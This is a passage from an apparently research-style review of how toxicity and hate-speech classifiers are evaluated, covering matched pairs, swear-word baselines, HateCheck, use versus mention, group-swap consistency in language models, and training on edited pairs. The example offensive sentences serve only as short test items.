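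The effect is large relative to the number of toxic comments. Raters who saw the context labelled only 16 comments toxic, and the group without context missed nine of them. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and some of the changes may reflect differences between the two groups of raters. In a larger experiment, workers also labelled more comments toxic when they had context. They labelled 1.5% of 10,000 comments toxic with context and 0.6% of another 10,000 without it.

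Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, conclude that researchers should stop treating toxicity as a property of isolated text. They define it as a relation between a perceived breach of norms and the stress or disruption that follows. On this view, nobody can be sure a sentence is neutral without knowing who said it, to whom and where. That is a strong position to apply to a test of sentence classifiers, given that about 95% of the labels stayed the same in the experiment with 250 comments. But it fits the "neutral" question "Can't you do anything?" fairly well, since that could be a plea to a friend or a jibe at a colleague.

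Researchers who want to include context could use the sociolinguists' Reddit collection, which stores the comment or post that each toxic half replied to. People could then rate the neutral halves as replies to the same text. The researchers would need a suitable task, because workers in the 2020 study tended to ignore context when they saw a whole thread. That study instead showed them only the previous comment and asked whether it was more, less or equally toxic compared with the one they were rating, so they had to read it.

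The classifier also needs the context to recognise the sarcasm. In 2020, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that showing classifiers the previous comment improved their accuracy. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of research on toxicity in software engineering, cites a 2022 study by Anuchitanukul and colleagues in which earlier dialogue did improve accuracy significantly. If a classifier reads single sentences, raters should judge the neutral half alone. A separate rating in context can then show how much hostility such a classifier cannot detect.

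## Whether a gap shows more than swear-word detection

A program could give a score of 1 to any text containing a word on a list of swear words and insults, and 0 to everything else. It would ignore topic, tone and meaning, but it would still score the two halves of most matched pairs differently and so show a large mean gap, because the words removed to write the neutral half are usually on the list.

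The ParaDetox test pairs show roughly how large a gap a program that only detects listed swear words would have. Deleting those words from the toxic halves raised the share that a classifier labelled non-toxic from 2% to 81%. Deletion can change a sentence's label only if the sentence contains a listed word, so at least 79% of the toxic halves contained one. If no neutral half did, the program would have a mean gap and a pair accuracy of at least 0.79. A few neutral halves may contain a listed word, which would lower both figures slightly. For comparison, the XLM-R classifier had a mean gap of 0.774 on the English pairs in the nine-language study, though on a different test set.

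A large gap therefore shows that the classifier isn't responding only to topic, but it could still be responding only to swear words. That matters a lot under Jigsaw's definition, because polite contempt is toxic and friendly swearing usually isn't, though it hardly matters if toxicity is defined as vulgar wording.

### Necessary words and sufficient words

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, separate two ways in which a word can matter to a classifier. A word is necessary if replacing it changes the label, and sufficient if adding it to other text is enough to produce the label. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary for a hate speech label, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not be sufficient, because most sentences about women are harmless. In simplified form, for a word $w$:

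$$\text{necessity}(w)=P(\text{not flagged after replacing }w\mid w\text{ present, flagged})$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(w)=P(\text{flagged after inserting }w\mid w\text{ absent, not flagged})$$

A matched pair is made by removing the offensive wording from a toxic sentence, so it tests roughly whether the toxic rating depends on that wording. It doesn't test whether the same wording would get a harmless sentence rated toxic. The word-list program flags any sentence that contains a listed word, but a classifier that recognises offence can rely on a swear word to flag an insult and still not flag a joke between friends that contains the same word.

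Telling the two apart takes control pairs like these invented ones.

| Control pair | First sentence | Second sentence | Correct labels | Word list's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile and friendly swearing | "Damn you and everyone like you." | "Damn, you're good at this." | Toxic, not toxic | Toxic, toxic |
| Polite hostility and polite neutrality | "I would rather not share a classroom with people like you." | "I would be happy to share a classroom with people like you." | Toxic, not toxic | Not toxic, not toxic |
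| Endorsed and condemned abuse | "He called her an idiot, and he was right." | "He called her an idiot, and he was wrong." | Toxic, not toxic | Toxic, toxic |
| The same sentence about different groups | "Immigrants make me sick." | "Women make me sick." | Toxic, toxic | Not toxic, not toxic |

In the first three rows, the word list gets one sentence right and one wrong, so its accuracy is 50% and its pair accuracy is zero. In the last row, the word list treats both groups alike, as it should, but misses the hostility in both sentences. A classifier has to be correct as well as consistent on such swaps. Most of these pairs also change the message, so they should be reported separately from matched pairs.

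### HateCheck

Many such controls already exist in HateCheck, a 2021 English test suite for hate speech classifiers. Its developers chose 29 functions after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society groups. Each function is a narrow ability, such as recognising hate that contains profanity or not flagging a positive statement about a group. The suite has 3,728 short test sentences, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 not. Many of the harmless sentences deliberately share vocabulary with the hateful ones, which makes the suite hard to pass with a word list.

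The published data also link related sentences, and Wang and Song count 2,046 such pairs. The two sentences have different labels in 600 pairs and the same label in the other 1,446, for instance when one is a misspelled version of the other.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the suite to ten languages, with 27 functions in most of them. It leaves out reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of a group use about themselves) and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. These are two of the cases where a word list would raise false alarms, so the multilingual version is a somewhat weaker test of whether a classifier only detects swear words.

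HateCheck counts abuse of individuals as non-hateful, so its labels need some changes to suit a toxicity classifier. Kim (2025), in *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, relabelled HateCheck and an existing extension as hateful, offensive or clean. Merging the hateful and offensive classes gives a label much closer to toxicity.

The first models tested on HateCheck, including two commercial ones, had serious weaknesses. BERT classifiers, for example, made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups. Results are now far better. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four language models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful sentences and on harmless ones, ranged from 0.953 to 0.966. A list of swear words could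 not reach that accuracy, because many of the hateful sentences are as plainly worded as "I hate women."

The scores may slightly overstate the models' ability, because HateCheck has been public for five years and the models may have been trained on its sentences. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained classifiers on HateCheck's test cases and found that the improvement carried over mostly to functions of the same class, while performance on ordinary hate speech data fell.

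### Swear words in harmless sentences

*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an offensive word alone is enough for Perspective to give a sentence a high toxicity score. The researchers took 2,671 words from three American television news programmes and put each into five harmless sentences, such as "We wrote ___ on the page" and "Did he say ___?" Two of them had judged 65 of the words offensive. Sentences with these words scored 0.48 on average, compared with 0.11 for the others, and 54% of the offensive words pushed at least one sentence above 0.5.

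Hede and colleagues conclude that Perspective was "not simply word-spotting", because about half of the offensive words never produced a score above 0.5. This result rules out a list on which every word counts the same, but not one that gives words different weights. The offensive words that stayed below 0.5 include "bozo", "hoax" and "mad", which any sensible weighting would put near the bottom. Ruling out a weighted list would require comparing scores for the same word in a hostile sentence and a harmless one.

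In the test, some inoffensive words, including "gay", "Muslim", "women", "killed" and "rape", also raised a sentence's score to 0.5 or higher. Another 325 inoffensive words, including "you" and "your", raised the average score by a smaller amount. Perspective was therefore sensitive to many individual words other than profanity, even though Jigsaw had already modified it to reduce the effect of identity terms.

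Friendly swearing is harder to find in test data, but HateCheck's reclaimed slurs are similar, and they caused problems for GLM, one of the four models that Wang and Song tested. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Much of this difference came from offensive words in friendly use rather than from the group mentioned. Of the 13 false alarms, 8 were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On sentences that were identical except for the group, GLM's extra false alarms for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8).

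### Quoted and condemned abuse

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who calls a colleague an idiot uses the word, and someone who reports the remark to a manager only mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) argues that classifiers that miss this distinction suppress people who argue against abuse, and that teaching them the distinction helps. It cites a 2018 error analysis with false alarms of the form "I deleted the [group] are dumb comment".

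Newer models can still make this mistake. In Wang and Song's tests, MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it (about 16%). The errors were spread evenly over the groups. MiniMax's explanations often identified the quotation but still gave the derogatory phrase as a reason for flagging the sentence, so the model seems to have recognised the sentence's structure and applied a stricter rule than HateCheck does. A moderator might want that rule for the worst slurs, but it gives the wrong answer when measuring hostility because it counts people who object to an insult together with those who made it.

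Such errors can distort comparisons between whole sources. Hede and colleagues had people rate 219 passages from the three news programmes on a scale from 1 (civil) to 10 (uncivil). *PBS NewsHour* averaged 3.87 and MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* 4.97. Perspective reversed the order, scoring *PBS NewsHour* 0.17 and *The Rachel Maddow Show* 0.15. Offensive words on *PBS NewsHour* were often in reports of what someone else had said, or came from a guest describing a bad experience. One teacher, for instance, called the idea of arming teachers "the stupidest thing" she had ever heard.

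### Hostility without swear words

The other reason for the reversed order was sarcasm. In one MSNBC passage, the host says of the president "I know he doesn't read" and suggests that someone read him the Constitution. People gave the passage 7.75 for incivility, and Perspective gave it 0.15. People rated a Fox News passage that calls journalists "psychos" and "too stupid to listen" only slightly higher, at 8.13, but Perspective gave it 0.80. A word list would produce this result, but the comparison is weaker evidence than a proper control pair because the two passages differ in many other ways and Perspective was built for short comments rather than 200-word transcripts.

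Kim found a similar pattern in a newer classifier, RoBERTa trained on tweets labelled hateful, offensive or clean. On other tweets from the same collection, the model mainly confused hateful with offensive text and picked out the clean tweets with little trouble. On the relabelled HateCheck, it frequently called hateful sentences clean. Kim attributes this partly to the model relying too much on obvious word cues and partly to the difficulty of the test sentences. A classifier that depends on crude words can therefore still do well on tweets, where those words separate the classes well.

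Kim also trained a version without offensive tweets. It separated hateful from clean tweets very well, but did far worse when the test included offensive ones. Matched pairs whose neutral halves contain no swearing could overstate a classifier's ability in the same way. These results come from a master's thesis and a single model architecture. The prompted models that scored above 0.95 on HateCheck evidently do much better on hate without swear words.

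### A single inoffensive word

Even if prompted language models don't depend on swear words, they can still depend on other words. The clearest case is "you". As described earlier, Yue found that replacing "you" with "they" lowered the share of comments that Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged. Yue also made the reverse swap in clearly harmless comments that contained "they" but no "you". Among replies deep in a thread, the share that Haiku flagged rose from 9.8% to 14.6%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they".

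These figures give a rough idea of how necessary and how sufficient "you" is for Haiku to flag a comment. Removing "you" cleared a net 31% of the harmless deep replies that Haiku had flagged (8.9 of 28.4 percentage points), but only 12% of the toxic comments it had flagged (8.9 of 74.0). Adding "you" led Haiku to flag a net 5% of the comments it had not flagged before (4.8 of 90.2). So "you" is rarely sufficient, and Haiku doesn't simply detect "you" the way a word list detects swear words. But the word influences Haiku's false alarms more than its correct flags.

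Adding "you" had a much smaller effect on conventional classifiers, changing the share of comments they flagged by −0.6 to +2.7 percentage points across 14 combinations of classifier and threshold. Replacing Perspective with a language model may therefore reduce one kind of dependence on single words but introduce another.

Some of the flags that disappeared may have been justified. One of Yue's examples is "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child." No rater had called it toxic, but it insults the person addressed, and changing "you" to "they" redirects the insult at someone else. A one-word edit can change the offence as well as the wording, so people have to check whether the two versions should have the same label.

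### Deciding whether a swap keeps the label

The same question arises when researchers swap one group for another. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, gave raters detailed instructions for answering it. The raters compared an original comment with an edited version meant to drop any reference to a group such as Muslims, and decided whether a toxicity classifier would cause harm by treating the two differently. They were supposed to ignore whether the claims were true or the groups comparable.

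The instructions include examples of both answers:

- "I hate white people" and "I hate straight people" should have the same label, because both are toxic.
- "Maybe the lead scientist is gay" and "Maybe the lead scientist is a woman" should also have the same label, because neither is toxic.
- "Can't trust a Christian, they don't have morals" is toxic, but the same sentence about a velociraptor is not, so this swap is unusable for a consistency test.

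Raters also judged whether the edited text was fluent, whether it still referred to the group indirectly, and how close its meaning was to the original's on a scale from 0 to 4. Indirect references are a common problem. "Cisgender athletes", for example, still refers indirectly to transgender athletes, because people rarely use the phrase in any other discussion. Two raters judged each pair and a third settled disagreements. All three were among the paper's authors, and they note that they were all white citizens of Western countries, which may have affected what they considered a neutral substitute.

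Fryer and colleagues used only harmless original comments. Many toxic comments in their source data were toxic only because of a slur. A slur both names a group and insults it, so replacing it removes the insult along with the reference to the group, and no swap can separate the two effects.

The researchers then scored the acceptable pairs with Perspective. Replacing Muslim terms with Christian ones lowered the score by an average of 0.08, while deleting the terms lowered it by 0.17. The two averages cover partly different comments, since deletion often left a broken sentence. Still, the difference suggests that Perspective gave higher scores to comments that mentioned any religion. If so, swapping one religion for another reveals only part of the effect. For comments about sexual orientation, rewrites by a language model lowered the score by an average of 0.25, but there were only 48 such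 pairs. Regression to the mean does not explain these drops, because the researchers chose the original comments by their human ratings, not their Perspective scores.

### Six older classifiers on women and Muslims

Balkır and colleagues used necessity and sufficiency to study how classifiers handle group names. They trained two BERT classifiers on each of three collections, one to detect hate speech and the other to detect abuse in general. Two of the collections, Founta and Davidson, contain tweets, and the third contains Reddit comments. They then took openly hateful HateCheck sentences about women or Muslims that the classifiers had flagged correctly.

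To estimate necessity, they removed the group's name, sometimes with other words, and had a language model fill the gaps. To estimate sufficiency, they kept the name and replaced other parts of the sentence. The language model was trained only on harmless text so that it would not add new abuse. They made about 100 altered sentences for each word.

| Classifier | Sufficiency: "women" | Sufficiency: "Muslims" | Harmless sentences flagged: women | Harmless sentences flagged: Muslims |
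|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 0.81 | 2% | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 0.82 | 2% | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 0.74 | 2% | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 0.41 | 31% | 22% |
| Reddit, hate | 0.71 | 0.88 | 36% | 82% |
| Reddit, abuse | 0.64 | 0.88 | 42% | 96% |

The harmless sentences are neutral or positive statements such as "I love Muslims". Five of the six classifiers flagged at least 78% of them when they were about Muslims. In those five, the group's name had a sufficiency of at least 0.74, so its presence was usually enough to get a sentence flagged, as a swear word would be with a word list.

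Low necessity indicated the opposite fault. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both groups on average, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims", so it often flagged a sentence whoever the target was. It flagged 72% of abusive sentences aimed at individuals, which a toxicity classifier should flag. But it also flagged 37% of sentences that attack objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", so an angry phrase could trigger it without a swear word or a person to offend.

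### Four language models on seven groups

The classifiers in that study are now several years old. Wang and Song asked whether current language models still treat groups differently, using the 421 HateCheck templates that have the same wording for all seven groups in the suite: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. The models labelled every version and gave a short reason for each label.

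For each group, the researchers calculated the excess error. Let $e_{tg}$ be 1 if the model mislabels template $t$ for group $g$, and 0 if it gets it right. With $T$ as the set of templates, the excess error is

$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left(e_{tg}-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h\neq g}e_{th}\right).$$

If the model misses a template only for women, the sum for women rises by 1 and the sum for each of the other six groups falls by 1/6. If it misses the template for all seven groups, the sums don't change. This removes the effect of difficult wording, just as a matched pair removes the effect of topic.

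| Model | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Hateful templates with different verdicts across groups | Excess misses for women (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 points (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 points (0.4 to 3.1) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 points (5.4 to 11.2) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 points (−0.1 to 1.5) |

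MiniMax has the lowest accuracy but is the most consistent across groups. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of consistency because one group's errors barely change the total. The 32 hateful sentences about women that Hy4 missed are only 1.2% of all the hateful sentences in HateCheck, so they lower its balanced accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points.

The third column is weaker evidence than the last column. *Jagged Judges* found that language models change 2% to 9% of their verdicts when someone repeats or trivially alters the request, although it used cases chosen to be uncertain. A template counts as having different verdicts if even one of its seven versions gets a different verdict from the rest. If each verdict were wrong at random 2% of the time, about 13% of templates would be counted this way. But random errors would affect all groups equally, so they cannot explain why two models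 missed so much more hate against women.

Hy4's 32 misses included "Women are just so sickening." Four of the misses contained profanity, which is further evidence that a swear word isn't enough for this model to flag a sentence. It flagged the same sentences as hateful when they were about other groups.

The models' explanations suggest that they missed some toxic sentences about women because they treated them as personal dislike of an individual. Hy4's explanations labeled "I really can't stand women like you" this way, but labeled the same sentence about trans people an attack on them as a group. This contrast appeared in Hy4's explanations for 22 of the 30 templates that it missed for women but got right for another group, and in DeepSeek's for 9 of 16. A program identified the contrasts by searching for set phrases, and a model's explanation may not give the actual cause of its verdict.

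Some of these readings are defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the identity. GLM treated a threat to murder "that woman" as a threat against an individual, and a human reader might have agreed that it was not hate speech. The same reading of "Women are just so sickening" is harder to defend. A toxicity classifier should flag both sentences, so the gap might be smaller if the models were prompted to detect toxicity instead of hate speech. Nobody has yet run that version of the test on these models.

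Wang and Song next added to the prompt HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess misses for women went from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4, from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek and from 1.6 to 1.5 for GLM. The gap did not close, and it is unclear whether it narrowed, because the intervals for the changes in Hy4 and DeepSeek run from a reduction of about 4 points to an increase of 0.5.

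The definition had a clearer effect on the results for immigrants. HateCheck treats them as a target of hate, but the definition does not mention immigration status. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its explanations for some of the new errors cited the absence of immigrants from the definition's list. A definition meant to make a classifier more even-handed can therefore make it miss more hate against groups the definition leaves out.

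### What classifiers learn from edited pairs

Researchers also train classifiers on edited pairs, hoping that a model will learn what makes a sentence hateful if it sees two nearly identical sentences with different labels. But the edits can create a new shortcut. If editors often make a sexist sentence harmless by removing the word "women", then "women" becomes a strong predictor of sexism in the training data.

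*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* tested this with BERT and with logistic regression, a simpler model based here on word counts. One version of each model was trained on original posts only, and the other on a mixture in which edited posts made up half of the data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. All the test tweets and the HateCheck sentences for sexism contained identity terms or gendered words. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the model trained on originals, and the figure after it is for the model trained on the mixture. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the two error rates.

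| Task, model and test | False alarms | Misses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, BERT, tweets | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% | 60.0% → 66.5% |
| Hate speech, logistic regression, tweets | 12% → 31% | 93% → 53% | 47.5% → 58.0% |
| Sexism, BERT, tweets | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% | 60.0% → 65.0% |
| Sexism, logistic regression, tweets | 19% → 29% | 71% → 56% | 55.0% → 57.5% |
| Hate speech, BERT, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% | 70.5% → 89.5% |
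| Hate speech, logistic regression, HateCheck | 45% → 50% | 47% → 28% | 54.0% → 61.0% |
| Sexism, BERT, HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% | 55.5% → 55.0% |
| Sexism, logistic regression, HateCheck | 32% → 60% | 65% → 32% | 51.5% → 54.0% |

False alarms rose in seven of the eight comparisons, which the paper interprets as over-reliance on identity terms. But misses fell in all eight, so the models trained on edits were also more likely to flag any post. Balanced accuracy improved in seven comparisons, which more flagging alone would not achieve. The models therefore seem to have learned something about the concept from the edits, as well as becoming more likely to flag identity terms. The exception was on the HateCheck sentences about sexism, where BERT flagged more without separating the classes any better. Comparing the two versions at thresholds that flag the same number of posts would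 show how much of the increase in false alarms comes from over-reliance on identity terms.

False alarms fell in only one case, BERT on hate speech in HateCheck. After training on edits, it correctly classified sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful. Just over half of the edits in its training data had changed emotional words like "hate" or "love", so it had seen many examples in which the group stayed the same but the attitude changed. Bertie Vidgen worked on both those edits and HateCheck, so the two datasets may also resemble each other.

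On HateCheck, BERT models trained only on edits to identity terms or other core features of hate had the most false alarms. Mixing in general edits, such as added negations, reduced false alarms for hate speech without lowering overall performance.

Training a toxicity classifier on ParaDetox pairs carries a similar risk. In many pairs, the toxic sentence contains a crude word that the neutral one lacks, so a model can get nearly all of its training pairs right by learning a list of crude words. Adding friendly sentences that contain swearing, labelled non-toxic, and polite but contemptuous sentences, labelled toxic, would make that shortcut less reliable.
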